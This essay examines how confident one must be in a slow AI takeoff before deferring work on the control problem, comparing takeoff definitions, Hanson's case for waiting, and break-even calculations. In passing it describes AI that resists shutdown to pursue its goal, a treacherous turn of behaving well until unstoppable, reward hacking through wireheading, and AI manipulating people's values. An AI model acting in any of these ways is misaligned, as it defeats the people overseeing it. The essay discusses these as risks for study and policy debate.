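# How confident in a slow AI takeoff one must be before leaving the control problem until later

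## What does it mean to say that control can be solved later?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in almost all areas. Researchers disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. The control problem is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people do what people intend, and that people can still correct them. Leaving this problem until advanced AI exists is called deferral, though critics call it complacency. If takeoff lasts decades, people might reasonably wait until they can study such systems. If it lasts weeks, any work not finished beforehand may come too late.

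People can favour deferral and still accept that the problem is real. In a 2015 essay quoted in *SSC Discussion*, the blogger Scott Alexander set out the case for early work in five steps: (1) humanity will eventually build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first; (2) progress will then continue to far above human level; (3) human survival will at that point depend on the AI's goals matching ours; (4) useful research is possible today; and (5) people should probably start now, since waiting for a clear and present need is unwise. Alexander gave each of the first three steps a probability of more than 95 per cent, and the last two only about 50 per cent. His readers mostly accepted the step about survival, but many saw no point in worrying yet.

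### The control problem

A computer program does what its instructions literally require, which is sometimes not what the programmer meant. Alexander's example in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) is Google Maps, which has occasionally suggested that people drive over a cliff. Google can fix this with a patch because a mapping program can't stop it from doing so. An AI system more capable than its makers might be able to stop them, and might have a reason to. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It couldn't calculate any more digits if its makers turned it off, so its best plans include staying on. While it was still weak, its best plan might be to behave well until nobody could stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The example predates large language models, which nobody gives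 a single one-line goal. But a system without malice could still pose this problem if its goal left out most of what people care about and it had enough ability to pursue that goal.

### Three ways to draw the line between fast and slow

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary. He distinguishes three speeds, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* reports: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Behind them stands a simple equation:

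rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention. Later the system would pass a "crossover" point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do it faster. If recalcitrance meanwhile holds steady or falls, growth accelerates. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that he could not rule out a slow one. The summary's author did not think the argument held, and thought its most controversial step was the one from increased effort to explosive growth or an early crossover.

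In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured takeoff from the first AI of near-human level to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or alternatively to a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They called a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test, which does not mention the length of the takeoff. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that lists his definition alongside Bostrom's, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, but a statistician could at least check Christiano's. Even a slow takeoff would be surprisingly fast by his definition, since output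 that doubles in four years grows at about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than two decades.

A short calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little time this can leave. Suppose that AI can do any work a person can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years before that growth began, AI output was about 1 per cent of human output. Over those four years the total went from roughly one unit to two, and a little growth in human output is enough to make it a full doubling. This world therefore passes Christiano's test and counts as slow. Yet people would have only about four years between an AI sector too small to notice and one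 that matched all human output, and a year later that sector would be three times as large.

A four-year takeoff is moderate under Bostrom's scheme but slow under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. A six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but it might still count as slow under Christiano's test, which is based on how the economy grew in the run-up, not on how long the last stretch took. Two people can therefore agree that takeoff will be slow while one is planning for several decades and the other for four years.

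In an essay that appears in his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" that if weaker systems already transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive, the large effects come sooner. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, asks people to stop using "slow" this way, because listeners will predictably take it to mean that they have more time. The post suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

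Economic tests may also be slow to register the capabilities that matter for control. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves around human level) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly its effect on the world grows). World output tracks impact, but whether people can still correct a system depends on its capabilities. Those may advance well before output grows if firms are slow to adopt the system or regulators hold it back.

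From here on, "fast" means months or less and "slow" means years or decades, following Cotton-Barratt and Ord, except where an author defines the terms differently.

### The same pace, fifty years or one

Even with the definitions settled, we cannot tell from a forecast of steady progress how long people will have. Alexander illustrates this in the *Superintelligence FAQ* with an invented IQ scale unrelated to real IQ. Computers start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year. He then keeps the same rate but puts the landmarks at different points on the scale.

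| Landmark | First scale | Year reached | Second scale | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the "village idiot" | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

(Two points a year would take the first computers from rat to chimp in ten years, not fifteen. The slip shifts the later dates on the first scale by five years and leaves the gaps between them alone.)

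On the first scale, AI takes fifty years to get from the level of an average human to Einstein's. Alexander accepts that it would then make sense to defer the control problem, because people could work with AI systems as equals, test and retest them, and bring far greater resources to the problem than anyone has today. On the second scale, AI goes from the level of an average human to Einstein's in one year, and from average to far beyond Einstein in six. He prefers the second scale on evolutionary grounds. Evolution took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from chimps to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within a species.

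That is only suggestive. Natural selection had no goal of producing physicists, so the time it took is a doubtful guide to how hard each step would be for engineers who do have that goal. Whichever scale is right, the example does show that the length of a takeoff depends on how far apart human abilities lie on the scale AI is climbing, as well as on how fast AI climbs it. An observer who sees only steady progress at the lower levels cannot infer that spacing. Six years counts as slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's threshold, and Alexander thought six years was starting to look like too little time.

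### Three claims inside deferral

"We can solve it later" contains at least three predictions, though it sounds like only one, about speed. A person can believe any one of them without believing the others.

One is that takeoff will be slow. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of a view along these lines.

Saying that control can be solved later also assumes that there will be enough time, which depends on how hard the control problem is and on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. *Should AI Be Open?* shows how easily this assumption gets combined with the claim about speed. Alexander writes that if AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, people will probably end up with many roughly equal AIs, which they can adjust until the AIs cooperate. Later in the essay, he weighs a world of hard takeoffs and difficult control problems against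 a world of slow takeoffs and no control problems. In this comparison he leaves out a slow takeoff with a difficult control problem, which would be the most severe test of leaving control until later.

Finally, deferral assumes that people will use the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe how this could go well. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might come to rival concern about climate change. The total amount of safety work could then be perhaps hundreds of times what came before. They present these as guesses, but the mechanism is plausible, since people tend to spend money on a danger they can see.

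Alexander gives two reasons for doubt. The first is competition. A developer who skips the testing has less to do than one who tests for years, and will win any fair race between them. The second is that people may waste the time a slow takeoff gives them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in the *FAQ* Alexander takes the comparison literally. A hundred colonists double their number every twenty years on a planet that can support ten billion, and they decide to think about overpopulation once Mars is three-quarters full. He calculates that by then 458 years will have passed and six will be left. The correct figures under those assumptions are about 523 and eight, but the colonists still let nearly all their time pass before they start.

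Deferral works only if all three claims hold, so one should be less confident in it than in a slow takeoff. Someone might be 95 per cent sure of a slow takeoff, 80 per cent sure that it would leave enough time, and 80 per cent sure that people would use the time if they had it. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives about a 61 per cent chance that deferral works.

A more recent form of deferral is to leave the work to AI. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, considers when people can wait for aligned superintelligence (superintelligent AI whose goals match what people intend) and rely on it to solve some other problem. This may be good advice for many problems, but it doesn't work for the control problem, because an aligned superintelligence would be the result of solving it. Less capable AI systems might still help with the research,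 but people would need to be able to trust that help.

### What exactly would wait

People who favour deferral may also want to defer different things. One might stop funding research on control. Another might release AI systems with fewer precautions, such as prior testing or limits on who has access. A third might keep funding the research and taking the precautions, but decline to slow AI development. There is no reason to expect the same level of confidence in a slow takeoff to justify all three.

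Research takes the fewest resources to continue, and the *FAQ* says little will have been lost if it turns out to be premature. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add a reason to focus it on fast takeoffs even if slow ones are more likely. Far less safety work will get done in total if takeoff is fast, so each extra piece would matter more in that case.

They warn against applying that reasoning to larger strategic choices, because those choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control, so it would be bad to have in a fast takeoff. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, so neuromorphic AI could make a fast takeoff less likely.

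Precautions at release depend less on takeoff speed than the other two do, because they guard against what a particular system can already do. A developer who expects thirty years of slow progress still needs to know whether the model it releases this month is safe.

Some people go beyond declining to slow development and treat slow takeoff as a reason to press ahead. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that builds on the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and is more likely if AGI comes soon. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) It also argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to trade some of the earlier time for the later. Besides confidence that takeoff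 will be slow, this argument needs the claim that pressing ahead now helps to make it slow, and somebody could accept the forecast and reject that claim. However, slowing a whole industry costs far more than paying for research, so a person could be sure enough of a slow takeoff to oppose a pause in development without being nearly sure enough to shut down the research.

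## What is the strongest case for waiting?

Robin Hanson thinks most research on the control problem can wait, even though it costs little. He has argued this since the late 2000s, when he shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson accepts that AI will be a large part of the world when it arrives and will deserve a fair amount of effort then. But he argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that people usually do best to leave a problem until it has appeared in some substantial form, because by then they will know more about it and have more to spend on it. On this view, anyone who wants to start earlier has to show that AI is an exception.

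### Hanson's rule and his exception

Hanson's main objection to early work is that it has no concrete design to study. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant can look for failures that have never happened because they have plans, and can ask what follows if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks. Nobody can examine an AI system that way before it has a design. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before someone needs it, and he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding one to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

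Hanson makes an exception for a scenario that he and Yudkowsky call "foom". A small team finds a big improvement to the design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find several more, and within hours to months the team and its AI are better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft. By then nobody can stop them, and nobody can know beforehand when the process will start, so the only safe time to work on control is before it does. Hanson agrees that people who expect foom should work on control now, but he thinks foom is very unlikely.

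Foom is a narrower idea than fast takeoff. If a dozen rival companies all went from human-level AI to far beyond it in the same six months, takeoff would be fast, but no single company would have overpowered the rest. So someone could share all of Hanson's doubts about foom and still expect a fast takeoff.

Without foom, Hanson expects the arrangements that restrain powerful organisations to restrain AI as well. Firms and governments are already more capable than any individual, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them tolerable. His example in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) is an AI that does the scheduling for a taxi firm. If it stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might do a lot of damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but they already run that risk with human managers,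 and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. He also expects many suppliers to offer systems of similar ability, so any one that went wrong would face many others. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a similar picture in their later essay "AI as Normal Technology".)

Hanson thinks that whether AI will develop like this depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the average forecast puts human-level AI two hundred years away. If it will arrive in one jump that could come at any time, the chance is about half a per cent each year, which Hanson told AI Impacts would be high enough to justify doing something. If it needs a great many small advances, it might take 10 per cent more or less than two centuries, so it would not arrive next year. He thinks the second case is closer to the truth because most innovation consists of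 many small improvements. The best locomotives, for instance, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, seemed to him a jump of ordinary size by the standards of the previous seventy years of computing.

However, smooth progress makes next year safe only if human-level AI is still far off. If the average forecast is ten years, 10 per cent either way means nine to eleven years, which leaves little time to save up. Hanson's case in 2019 therefore rested heavily on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century off. He based this partly on the views of experienced researchers, who he said agreed that they were not close. Nobody can rely on those views in 2026 without asking the researchers again. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that reasonable uncertainty leaves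 at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, enough to warrant research now. One critic replies that, without specific evidence, the chance in any single decade is far smaller than that, which would be a fair starting point for somebody who knew nothing about the current state of AI.

### How small a chance, and how many people

Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, put the probability of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent" because it requires many conditions to hold together. The advance would have to be a very large jump, improve the system's abilities broadly, and stay secret within one project. The AI would have to become an agent with plans of its own, its goals would have to change radically as it grew, and owners who were testing and monitoring a very profitable product would have to miss all this. A fast takeoff does not require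 all of these conditions, so his figure isn't an estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is.

The other figures attributed to Hanson are second-hand. Participants in one online discussion reported that he put the chance of a very small group's AI taking over the world at about 1 per cent, and that he thought even this made precautions reasonable. They also said he gave a range of 1 to 50 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI of every kind. When interviewers asked him in 2019 how likely AI was to pose a significant risk of harm without the extra safety efforts then under way, he gave no number and warned instead about crying wolf. He said that enthusiasts have announced for fifty years that the time for space colonisation is now, and that people may ignore them when it finally is.

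Hanson says the right amount of work on the problem is never zero, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to do more. He suggested that a hundred people thinking about the problem in general terms would probably be enough, and that ten might be. He is more bothered by how much attention AI gets from people who care about the long-term future. He thinks they should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to probability, with only a little extra for extreme consequences, because he doubts that anyone can judge how extreme a scenario is before exploring it. That reason is open to question, because if a hundred people are enough to explore a scenario, they may also be enough to find out that it deserves more than a proportional share.

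### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists make the advice to wait and learn more exact with the idea of option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, set out how it works. Arrow and Fisher considered somebody deciding whether to develop an area of wilderness. They can put off building until next year, but they can't bring the wilderness back once they've built. A simple comparison of expected benefits therefore overstates the case for building now, because it leaves out the value of being able to act on whatever people learn in the meantime. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

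We can apply this to control research with an invented example that has two periods, now and later. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that control is hard. If it is hard, people will lose 100 units of value unless they have carried out a research programme that costs 10 units. If it is easy, they don't need the programme. They can fund it now, before they know whether control is hard, or later, when they will know.

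Funding control research now costs 10 units whether or not control turns out to be hard. Waiting costs 10 units only if control is hard, so at a 50% chance of that, the expected cost is 5 units. The option value of waiting is the expected saving of 5 units.

Now add a 10 per cent chance that takeoff is fast and "later" is too late. People who waited would then have a 50 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 50. The expected cost of waiting becomes:

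0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5

Waiting still has a slightly lower expected loss than working on the control problem now, which has a loss of 10. If the chance of fast takeoff is 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 14, so working on it now is better.

There is also a middle course, close to what Hanson recommends. Suppose people spend 1 unit now on a small group that watches for signs of trouble and maintains the necessary skills, and that this halves the chance of being too late.

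| Chance of a fast takeoff | Expected cost of the full programme now | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of waiting with a small group at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.5 | 8.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 10.5 |

At 10 per cent, the small group is the cheapest choice. At 1 per cent, waiting and doing nothing would be cheapest, but only because this example sets the loss at just ten times the programme's cost. Few people who worry about losing control of AI think the ratio is that low.

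Hanson could fairly object that the example overrates early work, because it assumes that research done before the systems exist is as good as research done afterwards. Suppose the early programme works only half the time, and that people can repeat it later if there is still time. With a 20 per cent chance of fast takeoff, the expected loss from starting now rises to 17, against 14 for waiting. Waiting is then the better choice until the chance of a fast takeoff reaches one in three, compared with one in nine when early work was fully reliable. So people who agree about takeoff speed can still disagree about whether to wait, if they value early research differently.

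Arrow, Fisher and Henry advise caution about irreversible steps. Spending money on research is irreversible, but it can waste no more than the budget. Releasing an AI system that people can't control is also irreversible, and could do far more harm. Option value is therefore a better reason to delay the system than to delay the research, especially as research is one way people learn.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to the technology itself in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but may do serious harm. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors that have adopted the technology won't be able to switch back if there is a disaster. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as time passes without a disaster. They also find that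 if the harm grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more of its value lies in the future and it is therefore more worthwhile to give up some benefit today in order to learn. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm.

Anyone who would delay control research to learn more should also be willing to delay some uses of AI for the same reason. Hanson might reply that insurance and liability already make firms pay for the harm they cause, but an insurer can't cover losses larger than its assets. The model is also limited because it assumes society survives the disaster and can respond to it, while people who fear a loss of control worry there would be no chance to respond.

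### Waiting for real systems to study

OpenAI's Sam Altman and others who favour reaching AGI soon, with a slow takeoff, have a further reason to think later work is better. During a slow takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments usually regulate what they can see, and the public would have time to adapt. Each generation of AI could also help researchers control the next, which should be easier if the steps between generations are small.

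One argument against pausing AI development is that unused computing power might pile up, so that progress jumps when work resumes. One reader of this argument suggested that a pause gains roughly six months now and loses three months later. If so, pausing is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed that safety work could become several times more valuable during a slow takeoff, which would be enough to make pausing a mistake. Both figures are guesses, though, and as another reader pointed out, companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

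Even if the trade is a good one, it concerns the pace of development and is no reason to stop control research in the meantime. Work done now might make the months during takeoff more productive. Scott Alexander argued for this in the 2015 essay that set out his five steps. His readers had objected that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Alexander replied that the aim was to understand problems that affect whole classes of minds, not to write the code for a future AI. Engineers then wouldn't have to start with the basics when they had little time. If the fate of the Earth depended on building a faster-than-light ship by 2120, and nobody could even approach the speed of light until 2100, it would help if physicists had already discovered relativity.

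One of Alexander's examples was wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards seizes control of the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. He recalled an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds and selects other programs, which produced code that gave itself an absurdly high score. Another example was the risk that somebody could make an AI do anything by offering or threatening something enormous, even if it was very unlikely to happen. Alexander said he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AIs used neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor formal mathematical decision-making.

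Companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the work on wireheading was relevant. The worry about tiny chances of enormous rewards applies mainly to systems that explicitly calculate expected values, and language models mostly don't. The record is mixed, but much better than Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 would lead us to expect. It looks more like the version of the two-period example in which early work succeeds half the time.

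Alexander also gave reasons not to leave everything to people in the future, including the treacherous turn and the chance of a fast takeoff. Even without either danger, hard problems often take longer than people expect. The researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. Philosophers, he noted, had been working on Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution.

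### Can later money make up for lost time?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in August 2017. He offered four reasons that don't depend on foom:

- People's property rights may not survive if AIs become far more capable than people are, even if there are many AIs and no single one dominates.
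- Making an AI share human values is an extra constraint on its design and probably an expensive one. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, AIs that have them may never catch up.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AIs could probably use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and value. A person's property might be secure while their mind was not.

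A distinction Hanson made in the 2019 interview weakens part of this list. He said that Paul Christiano's argument about how AI might go badly without foom might show that the consequences would be worse, but not that the work had to start early. Much the same is true of the points about property rights and propaganda. They are reasons to fear the outcome, but they are reasons to hurry only if there will be little time between the warning and the danger. Dai's point about catching up is different because it depends on timing. If uncontrolled systems are cheaper to build and run, people who start on control late will be trying to displace products that customers already use.

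In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it and much less on the time taken. If he is right, a large effort after the warning can replace a small one before it. Others doubted this. One participant compared the control problem to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed from experience with software that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers.

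That formula was offered as a guess, but the number of people needed after a late start depends heavily on whether it is right. Suppose that ten people could solve the control problem in twenty years, and that a late start leaves only four. If output is proportional to total working years, fifty people could do it in the time remaining. Under the logarithmic formula, it would take 100,000. (With base-ten logarithms, ten people working for twenty years produce 20 units, and producing 20 units in four years requires a logarithm of 5.) An intermediate possibility in the same discussion is that the solution needs a single breakthrough that any small team might make, in which case more teams would mean a proportionally better chance.

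Dai added that Hanson's advice to save resources makes more sense for money than for people. Keeping researchers off the problem today doesn't produce more researchers later. A funder who saves may later find that everyone else has money to spend too, and that there still aren't enough qualified people to fund. Hanson answered that if there is nothing to move from one use to another, there is nothing to discuss. That is correct, but Dai's objection was that saving up people and money doesn't work, not that they can't be moved. Training people takes years, so this part of the case for waiting is weaker than it looks.

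Dai and Hanson disagreed most sharply about what kind of problem control is. Dai thought the safest approaches require answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century even if people started now, so a ten-year warning would be hopelessly short. Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use and expected progress to come from work on actual systems. When Dai quoted Christiano's estimates of a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35 per cent within twenty, Hanson called them "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Dai then asked how high such probabilities would have to be before substantial work became worthwhile. The exchange ended without an answer, which Hanson would need to give to defend his position.

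### How would anyone know when to start?

A plan to start work on the control problem later needs a way to tell when to start. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who wants to wait should be able to produce a schedule listing each task and its start date, and that people without one are just procrastinating.

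The comparison assumes a known date and a certain arrival, and we have neither for AI. An uncertain date could justify waiting if the likely dates were centuries away, but it makes waiting riskier if some of them are close. Hanson agrees that some people should always be thinking about the problem, so he could accept Russell's point as it stands, and he disagrees about how many people are needed.

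Yudkowsky's larger claim is that people will never all agree on a signal that it is time to start work on the control problem. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm mostly lets people act without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about smoke. He expects that people will be able to argue about every sign of advanced AI in the same way until the AI itself exists.

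Yudkowsky also thinks experts can't predict when AGI will arrive. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. They show that a confident expert may be wrong, but not how often. At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them offered anything.

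Yudkowsky and Hanson both point to the same kind of inconsistency in surveys of AI researchers. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Other researchers in the same survey, who were asked about every occupation instead, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that researchers have no real forecast to give. Hanson cites a similar gap between forecasts about what computers can do and forecasts about jobs, and concludes that the shorter forecasts are too optimistic. Yudkowsky's reading is safer, because the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong. But that reading should make us less sure of near dates as well as distant ones.

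Hanson has something like a schedule. He told AI Impacts that it might be time to set up a tracking system, and suggested asking experts to list the obstacles AI still faces and which it can handle. He also proposed following ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs are. Over twenty years of those ratings, the features that predict automation hardly changed. But job ratings measure AI's impact on the economy, which may lag behind its capabilities, and Hanson accepted that they don't track extreme possibilities. A list of obstacles would be a better guide to when control becomes urgent, although people could argue about each item.

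Hanson also expects companies to notice trouble in their own products. His *AI risk, again* (2023) responded to the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his argument that past changes in the growth of the world economy point to a transition lasting roughly a decade, which "seems plenty of time" for standard testing to find problems with an AI's goals. In the discussion below that reply, a critic objected that most software is sold full of bugs and that companies had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous. Hanson answered that firms watch their revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. That would catch the taxi scheduler, but not a system that served its customers well until it was in a position to stop.

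Yudkowsky might cite Hanson's reaction to ChatGPT as support for his own view. ChatGPT alarmed many people, but Hanson saw their alarm as another of the bursts of anxiety about automation that have come every few decades since the 1930s. But an individual or a funder can write down a signal in advance and act on it without everybody else's agreement. One candidate comes from Hanson himself, who said in 2019 that it was a fine time to deal with concrete problems in systems that people could already see, such as computer security and deepfakes. By that standard, it is no longer too early to work on controlling language models that write software and carry out tasks on their own, since they now exist, but work on systems that nobody yet knows how to build can still wait.

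## How sure would one have to be, given the stakes?

Wei Dai asked Hanson how probable rapid progress would have to be before substantial work on control became worthwhile, but did not get a number. For fast takeoff, one can calculate this threshold from four quantities: the loss to be avoided, the cost of the early work, how much that work would help in a fast takeoff, and how much it would help in a slow one. Nobody knows any of these precisely, but the calculation shows how much each one matters. Some people who disagree about deferring the work turn out to disagree about something other than takeoff speed.

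### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability of a fast takeoff, and treat every other takeoff as slow. Let L be the loss if people permanently lose control of AI, and let C be the cost of some piece of early work, in the same units. Suppose the work makes this catastrophe less likely by an amount a in a fast takeoff and by an amount b in a slow one. Its expected saving is then qaL + (1 − q)bL, so it is worth doing if

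qaL + (1 − q)bL > C

Dividing both sides by L and solving for q gives a threshold. If the work helps more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one (a is greater than b), it pays whenever

q > (C/L − b) / (a − b)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Subtracting it from one gives the required confidence, which is how sure someone must be of a slow takeoff before dropping that work.

Suppose a research programme costs one ten-thousandth of what people stand to lose, makes catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely in a fast takeoff, and does nothing in a slow one. It breaks even if the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.0001 divided by 0.02, or 0.5 per cent, so a person would have to be 99.5 per cent sure of a slow takeoff before cancelling it. If the programme cost twenty times as much, the break-even probability would be 10 per cent, and 90 per cent confidence would be enough.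 These figures are invented, as are those for the three other cases in the table.

| Measure | C/L | a | b | Break-even probability | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research programme | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| The same programme at twenty times the cost | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Small programme that also helps a little in a slow takeoff | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | below zero | no confidence is enough |
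| Small programme that does a little harm in a slow takeoff | 0.0001 | 0.02 | −0.0001 | 1% | 99% |
| Costly slowdown of AI development | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 22% | 78% |

In the third case, the programme is worth its cost even to someone certain that takeoff will be slow, because a cut of one-twentieth of a percentage point is worth five times what it costs. Some research could plausibly help in this way. For example, a proof that one approach to building AI can never be made safe would be worth more the earlier it came, because companies could change course before spending so much on that approach. However, b includes only what early work adds to the work people will do later anyway. If a larger effort during takeoff would produce the same proof in time, b is close to zero, as Hanson would expect. Any option value lost by starting now belongs in C.

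The fourth case allows for Hanson's worry about crying wolf. If early warnings make people less willing to listen in a slow takeoff, b is negative. A small harm of this kind doubles the break-even probability, but the required confidence is still 99 per cent.

Some work, such as negotiating a treaty that would take ten years to come into force, helps more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. The inequality then reverses, and confidence in a slow takeoff becomes a reason to start the work now. If a treaty costs one ten-thousandth of the loss, and would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point in a slow takeoff but not at all in a fast one, it is worth pursuing as long as the probability of a fast takeoff is below 90 per cent.

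The confidence required therefore depends on the measure being considered. On the figures in the table, somebody who is 95 per cent sure of a slow takeoff should keep the small programme, drop the one that costs twenty times as much, and oppose the slowdown. These choices are consistent, although people on both sides of the argument often treat the three decisions as one.

### What the stakes come to in money

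The ratios in the table are easier to interpret in dollars. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, a ratio of 0.0001 comes to $1,000 for each person at risk, or roughly $340 billion for the United States alone. A ratio of 0.002 comes to $20,000 each, nearly a quarter of annual US output per person.

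A research programme might cost much less than that. Ten billion dollars is about $29 for each American, or three-millionths of the value of their lives. If spending that sum reduced the risk from a fast takeoff by 2 percentage points, the break-even probability of a fast takeoff would be about 0.015 per cent, and almost nobody could be sure enough of a slow one to cancel the programme. But 2 points is a lot to expect from ten billion dollars. If the reduction were a hundredth of a point, the break-even probability would be about 3 per cent. At a thousandth of a point it would be 29 per cent, and many people who worry about fast takeoff would have to agree that the money was better spent elsewhere. Counting lives in other countries would lower all of these thresholds. Hanson's complaint that early researchers have no concrete design to study amounts to a claim that *a*, the reduction in risk,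 is tiny. It could justify deferral even for somebody who thinks a fast takeoff quite likely.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a fuller calculation of this kind. He assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend each year to make it less likely to kill everyone. His main results leave out future generations, so they don't depend on how much the distant future matters. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. He notes that the country gave up about 4 per cent of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

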